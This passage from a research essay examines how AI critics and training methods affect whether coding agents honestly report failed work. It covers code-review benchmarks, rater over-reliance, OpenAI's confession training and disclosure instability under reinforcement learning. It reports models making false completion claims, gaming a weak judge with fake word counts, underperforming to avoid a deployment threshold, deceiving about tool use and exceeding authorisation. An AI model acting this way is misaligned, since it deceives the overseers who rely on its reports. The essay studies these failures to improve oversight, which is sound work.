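On CRBugBench's private code, the same agents' results fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Bugs were also harder to find in large changes and, after adjusting for other factors, in changes meant to fix another bug. The order-file repair is a bug fix, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing one may focus on whether the fix looks plausible and pay less attention to new problems.

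Across six leading models, the reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, running code in only about 8% of their steps.

For catching false completion claims, the most worrying failures are those in which the AI reviewer believed the author's description of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code didn't do that, but every model tested approved the condition. An agent that describes its repair as handling every order file could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. Yang and colleagues found only a few such cases in a small sample they inspected by hand, so their findings don't show how common the problem is.

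The benchmarks measure review of the finished change, not of the steps the agent took to make it. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a critic that evaluates an agent's entire trajectory, the full record of its work on a task. In the running example, that record might show that the agent never tried an empty file. Such a critic could also catch an agent that falsely claims to have run tests, even if the finished code contains no trace of this.

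### Does a person still add anything?

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of CRBugBench's open-source bugs, compared with 50% for people alone and 71.9% for the agent alone. The human figure is 50% because half of the bugs came from human reviews and the other half had escaped them, so it doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The combined figure is the half that people had found plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821). It assumes that people would still find everything they found before and would accept every correct comment from the agent.

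Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code and helped them find more minor problems, but didn't help them find more serious ones, save them time or make them more confident. So raters may not benefit from everything a critic finds. For example, finding a badly named variable won't make a failed repair that crashes on an empty file lose a comparison.

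### False alarms

The bug benchmarks provide little evidence of how often critics reject sound work, because every change in them contains a known bug. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review on CRBugBench. Even a working change can attract comments, so a rater who treated any comment as proof of failure might reject nearly everything. The false alarm rate depends on how well raters can tell which comments describe real failures, and the benchmarks don't test that.

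A critic whose comments are mostly useful can still miss most bugs. In CR-Bench-v2, AI judges considered 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend testing reviewers on known bugs before relying on them. They also found that three expert developers often disagreed about how to classify the same comments, so whether a comment is useful is partly a matter of opinion.

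OpenAI chose to reduce false alarms in its deployed reviewer even though this meant missing some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

They make the opposite choice for the automated checks that supply rewards during training, accepting more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

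That may suit a reward for writing correct code, but frequent false alarms also encourage vague admissions of failure. A developer who trains with a sensitive critic could limit this risk by counting a false completion claim as caught only after someone reproduces the failure, for example by running the repaired code on the input the critic named.

OpenAI's deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. For comments on changes written by people, the rate is 53%. These figures show how useful the reviewer is, but they aren't error rates, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

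### AI judges and AI-written code

A critic may be less reliable on code written by AI, which is the code that raters have to judge during AI training. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models could judge whether short Java and Python functions did what their descriptions required. People had written some of the functions, and the same eight models had written the rest. The models' judgments were checked against the results of running tests on each function.

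The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, approved 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it approved 35% of the wrong functions but rejected 54% of the correct ones. It rejected wrong functions more often than correct ones by only 22 percentage points in Java and 11 in Python. In the cases that Crupi and colleagues examined, the most common reason for approving wrong code was a failure to detect wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required.

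All eight judges approved more of the AI-written Java functions than actually passed the tests, but fewer of the human-written ones. That contrast exaggerates the bias, because every human-written function had passed its tests, so no judge could overrate it. Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct Java functions written by people, but only 28% of all the correct Java functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of those written by AI. Part of this difference may not be bias, because the models probably wrote correct functions mostly for the easier problems.

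Newer models find far more bugs than these older judges, but there is some recent evidence of a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex on problems reviewers had already identified in OpenAI's own code. It found a smaller share of them in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing power. They still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, because developers act on its comments about Codex's code nearly as often. That evidence doesn't cover problems the reviewer never mentions.

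Crupi and colleagues also tested whether their judges could spot artificial bugs. They took functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both correctly approved, and used a program to break each one with a small random change. Each judge rejected at least 88% of the broken versions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. It had caught only 65% of the wrong Python functions in the main test, so a critic's success on artificial bugs can greatly overstate how well it detects ordinary failures. Some of its rejections of the broken functions may also have been luck, because it rejected 36% of the Python functions after a rewrite that left their behaviour unchanged.

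Using a different model as the judge may not help much. GPT-4-turbo's approval rate for its own Java functions was 41 percentage points higher than their test pass rate, but the gap was also 19 to 35 points for other models' functions. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's extra leniency towards its own code was negligible, and they found no favouritism in the other reliable judges. A developer who has one company's model review another's code may therefore still approve many failures.

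## When does AI advice lead raters astray?

A critic can mislead a rater by reporting a fault that isn't there or by missing one that is. Suppose an agent's repair of the order-file function works, even on an empty file, and the agent reports "fixed". The critic falsely warns that the function crashes on a file with only one price. A rater who accepts the warning will think the agent falsely claimed success. If a second agent's repair also works but that agent reports "this may still fail on small files", she will take this for candour and prefer it, rewarding a mistaken admission over a true report of success.

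Now suppose the repair does crash on an empty file, the agent reports "fixed", and the critic finds nothing. A rater who takes this to mean the code works may skip the tests she would otherwise have run. She then rates the false claim above an honest admission of failure, which she might have preferred working alone.

The first error raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a rater working alone wrongly fails 15% of sound repairs, and a critic wrongly flags 20%. If she also accepts every warning from the critic, and the two err independently, she will fail 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32% of sound repairs. That is above the 30% limit in the earlier example where a caught false claim earned −1, so an agent with working code would earn more by calling it broken.

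The second error lowers the detection rate. The earlier rater caught 30% of failures alone and about 49% with a critic that finds a third of them, assuming she kept searching as hard as before. If she instead leaves the searching to the critic and accepts 80% of its correct warnings, she catches only 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%, which is worse than having no critic. With a critic that finds 72% of failures, she would catch 58% without searching herself. Trusting a critic when it reports no failures therefore does the most damage when the critic is weak.

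### False alarms when most work succeeds

Suppose an agent reports success on 100 repairs, but 20 of them failed. A critic flags 80% of the failed repairs and wrongly flags 20% of the working ones, so 16 of its 32 flags are on working code. The table shows how these results change with the agent's success rate if the critic stays the same.

| Failed repairs in 100 | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Failures among unflagged repairs |
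|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 83% | 1 of 77 (1%) |

As the agent improves, its claim that a repair worked is more likely to be true, whether or not the critic flags it. An agent that knows its code works still faces the same 20% chance of a false flag in every row, but a sensible rater should respond to flags differently. When only five repairs in 100 have failed, a flag raises the chance of failure from 5% to 17%, so a rater who has to guess should still believe the report. She then ignores the four correct flags along with the 19 wrong ones, and the critic doesn't help her detect failures. If she accepts every flag instead, she punishes almost five true reports for each false one.

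She can avoid this choice by checking the flags. If each one includes an input, she can separate the four real failures from the 19 false alarms with 23 short runs. She can't check a flag this way if it only describes the logic as fragile, because she has no input to run.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows the same shift on real programs. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and then review the drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original draft or a corrected version.

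| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's reviews increased the number of correct programs by 15 when it reviewed its own drafts, but reduced it by ten when it reviewed Claude's, which were better to begin with. If it had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six and broken about eight, so Claude's lower failure rate is enough to eliminate the benefit. The rest of the loss must have other causes, and one may be that Claude's few failures were harder to fix.

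A reviewer that breaks a working draft has in effect acted on its own false criticism. In one case, GPT-5.5 deleted a working program's check for an edge case, much like deleting the check for an empty order file. Xiang and colleagues note that their prompt never asked the reviewer to decide whether the draft needed changing, which may have encouraged needless rewrites.

Asking an AI critic to explain its verdict may also make the verdict less accurate. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a proposed fix. This is a problem for rater assistance because a verdict without an explanation gives the rater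 little to check. Jin and Chen suggest testing both the original code and the model's proposed fix before accepting the criticism. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest.

### An experiment on checking facts

These calculations rely on assumptions about how raters respond to advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured this for fact-checking, not for code. They asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether a sentence in an answer from Google's Gemini was accurate, and allowed them to search the web. The researchers had screened these raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They used carefully produced human labels for 1,918 sentences as ground truth.

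The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

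Routing by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The accuracy figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so the combined system never passed those to a person. An agent trained against such a system could learn to produce failures that the AI confidently misjudges.

The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output to see which parts helped on the 280 uncertain sentences. The table compares raters who saw the main versions with unaided raters. "Worse" and "better" mean statistically significant differences.

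| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
| Quotations and reasoning, without a verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
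| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest versions of the AI advice improved raters' accuracy most when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, so they didn't significantly raise accuracy overall. Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score, even though they had read warnings that the material could be misleading.

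Only the version with search results and quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The exact gain is slightly uncertain because the table's unaided scores imply an overall accuracy closer to 67%. The opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them. That version had twice as much text as any other.

In a follow-up, the majority answer among raters who saw the quotations was right for 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Raters who judge code every day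 may resemble this later group more than the first.

Jain and colleagues divided their results by whether the AI was right, but not by the kind of mistake it made. Their figures therefore combine raters who rejected a true sentence because the AI wrongly criticised it with raters who accepted a false sentence because the AI approved it. These are different problems for candour, and a developer would want to measure them separately.

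Jain has since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better judges of AI behaviour by combining people and AI. It has about $11 million in grants and pledges from Coefficient Giving. It plans to spend its first six months on judges for conversations and for full records of agents' work, and to publish a leaderboard that compares human, AI and combined judges. One idea is to call in a person when the AI is unsure, as in the fact-checking experiment. Later, the group wants leading AI companies to use such judges in training. If its leaderboard includes agents' reports on their own work, it could show how often judges detect false claims that a task is complete, a rate missing from existing studies.

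### From facts to code

A person judging a bug fix, like a person checking a fact, has to decide how far to trust advice she can't fully verify. A confident verdict with a plausible explanation could mislead her in either task. The kind of advice that worked best for facts has a counterpart in code. A critic could show the rater the file it tried, the command it ran and the error that came back, instead of saying "this repair is broken".

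The same approach could help when the critic finds no problems. If the critic lists the inputs it tried, instead of only reporting "no problems found", a rater may notice that the list doesn't include an empty file and try one herself. The fact-checking experiment didn't test this, because its AI always had search results to show.

Other differences make code harder to judge than factual claims. A list of successful runs can't settle whether a repair counts as "fixed" the way a quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is true. The routing method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The fact-checker met that condition fairly well, but a critic that has misunderstood what a project needs may approve the wrong code with full confidence.

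Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested over-reliance on AI in code review. Yang and colleagues cite this controlled study as evidence that AI reviews don't help developers find more serious problems. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 people, all but one of them professional developers. Some reviews were written from scratch, some started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, and some started from a review that covered every planted problem, which the researchers falsely presented as automatic.

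ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had kept everything useful in ChatGPT's review and searched the rest of the program as well as unaided developers did, they would have found roughly 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5, or 71%. Part of the shortfall could arise because people and ChatGPT found the same easy problems. But the developers also seem to have searched less widely, since their comments covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for unaided developers.

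The participants also kept most of the issues ChatGPT gave them, an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 in each review. Many of those issues were real but minor, so this doesn't show that the participants accepted false criticisms. The researchers planted mostly quality problems, such as duplicated code, and avoided obvious bugs such as crashes. The participants wrote comments and never had to decide whether a program worked, so the experiment didn't measure how often they detected failed code.

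Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. If raters worked in the same order, the developer would get the faults they find on their own as well as those the AI critic finds. The developer could also measure how often raters change a correct verdict to a wrong one after reading the critique.

Developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) had similar worries about newer tools. Some feared that false positives would distract them from real issues, and others were concerned about over-reliance. The interviews recorded opinions and didn't measure how often a critic stronger than GPT-4 would mislead a rater.

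### Faults that both models miss

AI advice helps raters less when the advising model makes the same mistakes as the model that did the work. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 position paper that argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, concedes that an agent may fail to flag the kinds of vulnerability its own model family tends to write. It also warns that an AI may approve a change without comment when an unsure person would admit to being unsure. Its main remedy is to require agreement from several agents, perhaps based on different models, before a change goes through.

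Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites that paper's finding that on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

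Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated on preference comparisons as judges from the same provider. Switching to a model with a different design may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised kind of judge. The data can't rule out that some of these shared "errors" reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

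Song tested pairs of reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code. The records indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the originals. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also fragile because the records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output.

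Planted errors can also show whether two critics miss the same things, but not whether a critic misses the writer's own mistakes, since the writer didn't make the planted ones. The contest programs contain real mistakes, and GPT-5.5 fixed most of its failed drafts on a second look, which suggests that a model can often see its own errors. Claude fixed more of those drafts, but it was also the stronger programmer, so the difference doesn't measure GPT-5.5's blind spots. OpenAI found more direct evidence of a shared weakness when its reviewer caught a smaller share of known problems in code from OpenAI's own coding agent.

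People and AI critics also tend to miss the same problems. On the open-source part of CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. If the agent had done equally well on both groups, it and the reviewers together would have caught about 86% of the bugs instead of 82%. The overlap is partial, since people were relatively better at finding maintainability problems and the agents at finding severe ones.

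Blind spots that a critic shares with the agent whose code it reviews may do less harm to the agent's candour than to the quality of the code. If neither model considers the case of an empty file, the agent knows of no failure to admit, and its false claim that the code works is an honest mistake. If the agent has seen the code crash and hides it, a critic with the same abilities has a fair chance of finding the crash, provided it can run the code or read the record of what the agent did. A critic that sees only the changed lines may miss a crash that the agent knew about and could have reported.

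## Can candour be trained without detecting failure, and is detection enough?

An agent that sees its repair crash on an empty file has evidence of a failure that raters and critics may never find. It has little incentive to report the crash if doing so loses it the reward for a repair that looks finished. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove that penalty by training a model to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty.

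OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the procedure. The model answers a request as usual, then receives a further message prompting a confession. In the confession, it lists what its answer should have done, including unstated requirements, marks whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it found ambiguous or uncertain. A separate reward model scores how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well the confession covers the uncertainties. That score counts only towards the confession's reward, so nothing the model confesses changes the reward for its answer.

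In the running example, the agent could report "fixed, all tests pass", keep whatever reward a rater gives it, and then earn a second reward by confessing that the code crashes on an empty file. The same admission would have reduced the first reward under the single score in the earlier examples.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts, disobeyed instructions and other misbehaviour. On average, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That total includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed is higher. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) gives a more direct figure for some of the cheating tests,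 in which the model confessed nearly 90% of the times it broke the rules.

### A judge that couldn't count

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment that used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts whose sentences contained set numbers of words. A weaker OpenAI model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions.

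In one case, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. Tricks like this worked on the weak judge, which got worse during training at spotting answers that broke the word limits. The answers scored better with this judge while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse.

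The confessions became more accurate, although the model could have learned to repeat the false counts in them, since the same judge scored them too. By the end of training, the model confessed in nearly every case where it had broken the limits. For example, it confessed that it had labelled the sentences in the chef's letter with word counts but had failed to meet them.

So a judge that often misses a fault on its own can still train a model to admit it. But this judge could probably check a fault once the confession had pointed it out, since counting the words in one named sentence is easy.

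### Why honesty can be the easier route to reward

Barak and colleagues explain the result with a hypothetical programming task in which a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that works and a 50% chance of writing one that tricks the grader. Trying to trick the grader therefore earns more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, a denial might also fool the judge half of the time, but the model can support an honest confession by showing exactly how the trick worked. Honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time.

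This argument can be written as a threshold like the earlier ones. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and d the probability that it catches a false denial. A denial earns the reward with probability 1 − d, so admitting the failure earns more when

v + d > 1.

If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions, it needs to catch only a little over 5% of false denials for honesty to earn more than denial. In a preference comparison, raters had to catch more than half. The judge should accept most admissions that name the empty file, because it can confirm them with a single run. Detection still matters, because if the judge never caught a false denial, denying would always earn the reward and honesty could at best equal it.

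Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't rule out this result, because a confession that demonstrates the fault changes what the judge believes.

The advantage shrinks when a failure is hard to demonstrate. For example, an agent may suspect that it misunderstood which prices the developer wanted to average, and the judge can't confirm that by running the code. The judge must also reject false admissions, or the model will learn to confess to everything, much as Anthropic's agents learned to add excessive disclaimers. Barak and colleagues found little sign of false confessions. When the model had behaved well, it usually either said so or didn't mention the misbehaviour, before and after confession training.

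### Failures the model hasn't noticed

OpenAI reports that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that it failed to confess more often when it was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. For example, an agent that never tried an empty file wouldn't know that one causes a crash, so it couldn't confess to it.

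Partial doubt is harder to draw out than certainty. Suppose the agent gives its work a probability u of having failed, and the judge accepts every true report of success and rejects every false admission. Admitting failure earns uv on average, and reporting success earns 1 − ud. Admitting failure therefore earns more when

u > 1/(v + d).

If v is 0.95 and the judge catches 60% of false denials, an agent should admit failure once it is about 65% sure that it failed. If the judge catches only 10%, the agent must be 95% sure. A weak judge may therefore be enough to train a model to admit the failures it is certain of, but not the ones it only suspects. OpenAI's confessions have a separate place for uncertainties, where a model might report some of those suspected failures.

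Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name a requirement it had failed as a result, and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. The results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. The researchers considered most of these cases borderline.

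A confession can also miss problems that its format doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model's private reasoning may reveal more of these, because it isn't restricted to a fixed list of questions.

Confessions don't change what a user reads first, either. OpenAI says confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so an agent could still tell the developer "fixed" and admit the crash only when asked to confess. Showing users the confession would give them the same information as a candid failure report. But if OpenAI started using confessions to mark down the answers, admitting a failure would again reduce the model's reward.

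OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computing power. eWeek asks whether more powerful models could learn to make confessions that seem honest while cheating in subtler ways. The threshold suggests that they might, because a model that learned to deny failure more convincingly would lower d.

### Training on tasks that cannot succeed

A developer can also avoid the detection problem by giving a model tasks that it is bound to fail. OpenAI did something similar when it trained its critic on inserted bugs, because the trainers knew where the fault was. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

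Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model didn't have, or were too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's web browser or made it return error codes. OpenAI also removed essential material from users' requests, such as the image a question was about. If the model claims to have done the impossible part, the claim must be false, so nobody has to search the work for a fault.

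OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, its previous leading reasoning model. It counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. This category is narrower than false completion claims, which can be honest mistakes.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
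| Questions about a missing image, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, deceptive responses fell by 64% to 90%. AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, has a wider range of flawed and unanswerable questions. The share of these that the model wrongly tried to answer fell only from 56% to 47%. The training may have helped less with unfamiliar problems, although AbstentionBench also measures something slightly different. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much of any improvement came from the impossible tasks.

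### Does this candour carry over to hidden failures?

An agent trained on impossible tasks could learn a narrow lesson, such as admitting failure whenever a tool returns an error. That wouldn't help with the order-file repair, where every test passes and the only sign of the problem is an empty file.

Planted failures encourage the agent to admit ordinary ones only if it can't tell the two apart. Suppose raters catch 40% of ordinary failures and all of the planted ones. If the agent can't tell them apart, planted failures need to make up only slightly more than a sixth of all failures for the average detection rate to pass one half. If it can, the planted failures add nothing to the reward for admitting an ordinary one. A planted failure such as a missing network connection is easy to recognise. A developer could make the difference less obvious by planting tasks that look routine and checking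 the results with thorough hidden tests.

A model may still become more candid than its rewards require, and OpenAI has some evidence of this from ordinary use. It ran an automated monitor over the private reasoning of o3 and a nearly final version of gpt-5-thinking, in conversations representative of real traffic and without planted obstacles. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The private reasoning could contain evidence that a rater reading only the answer would miss.

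This suggests that some of the candour carried over, but the newer model may also have had fewer failures to hide. In OpenAI's own tests, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. The monitor couldn't flag mistakes that the model itself had overlooked, and it might miss deception that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

Reports on later models don't show steady progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a check for a deceptive behaviour that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. When GPT-5.5 continued coding sessions recorded inside OpenAI, it acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did, though nearly all the problems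 in these sessions were of low severity. These results compare successive models, so they can't isolate the effect of training on impossible tasks.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test doesn't measure candour, because an agent can stay within its authorised scope and still falsely claim success. OpenAI's updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

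A developer could test carry-over directly by training two copies of a model, only one of them on impossible tasks. The developer could then compare how often each copy admits faults that it has detected and hidden tests confirm, but raters miss.

Confession training may depend less on honesty carrying over to routine work from tasks designed to test it. Its judge doesn't have to determine whether an answer really succeeded, so Barak and colleagues hope to use the method throughout a model's ordinary training. The model would then practise confessing on both kinds of task.

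### Perfect detection with a reward that ignores the report

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite situation in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* A program caught every failure, but the reward depended only on whether the model had solved the problem. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target.

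Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, first learned to admit failure from 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate statement that no solution had been found. It then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a failed attempt earned the same reward whether the model admitted the failure, said nothing or claimed to have succeeded.

This matches the bottom row of the earlier table of rewards, where even perfect detection only makes the rewards for the two reports equal. The reward therefore gave the model no incentive to stay candid or to stop being candid.

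Feng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times, changing only the random choices, such as the order of the puzzles. The share of failures that the model admitted, which they call disclosure, ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490. The standard deviation of disclosure was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The two were almost uncorrelated, so a developer who checked only the solve rate could not have told a candid model from an evasive one.

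Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 0.677 before reinforcement learning to 0.628 after it. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below, so at this stage training had made candour unpredictable but had not eliminated it.

When the model didn't admit a failure, it often claimed success. In one example, the target was 10 and the model wrote "Yes! Verify", but the expression it submitted came to 15. Across the 20 runs, between 9% and 28% of failures included a false claim like this.

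The researchers found similar instability in several other settings.

| Model and task | Runs | Share of failures admitted | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding the shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
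| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, with a prompt asking it to report failure | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |

The figures for the 32B model probably understate its candour, because they come from a cautious automatic detector that misses some admissions. The solve rates of the 32B and 7B models also varied a lot, so the contrast between skill and candour is clearest in the smaller models. Candour was more stable in some other experiments. Phi-4 kept admitting most of its failures in a small test, and candour stayed between 0.673 and 0.814 across eight runs with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

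### How small differences grow

Very small changes altered the outcome. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the data and random seed the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch of calculations. This matters only because computers round their results, yet disclosure ended anywhere between 0.186 and 0.848. In another test, they restarted training ten times from the same saved point halfway through, with different random sampling. The results ranged from 0.112 to 0.880, the widest spread in eight tests of this kind.

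They found the same instability in a behaviour unrelated to failure. They taught a model to begin about half of its answers with "Thanks for the question", with nothing to indicate which half. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that began with the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a label in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Behaviour tied to a clear cue therefore survived training that never rewarded it. A failed puzzle has no such label, so the model has to detect the failure itself.

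Even telling the model that it had failed made little difference to how often it admitted failure. The researchers stopped the model after its last attempt, inserted the paragraph break that normally came before an admission, and let it continue. It then admitted failure 83% of the time, compared with 71% without intervention. Adding a message that the checker had found the attempt incorrect raised the 83% rate by only about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In a related test, supplying the first two words of an admission raised the rate by 14 points over the paragraph break alone. So a model can be told accurately that it failed and still not report it, although an inserted message may not work in the same way as the model's own recognition of a mistake.

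### Credit that counts against admissions

The training method also penalised admissions indirectly. The model wrote eight attempts at each puzzle, and the algorithm gave every word in an attempt the same credit:

credit = reward for the attempt − average reward for the eight attempts.

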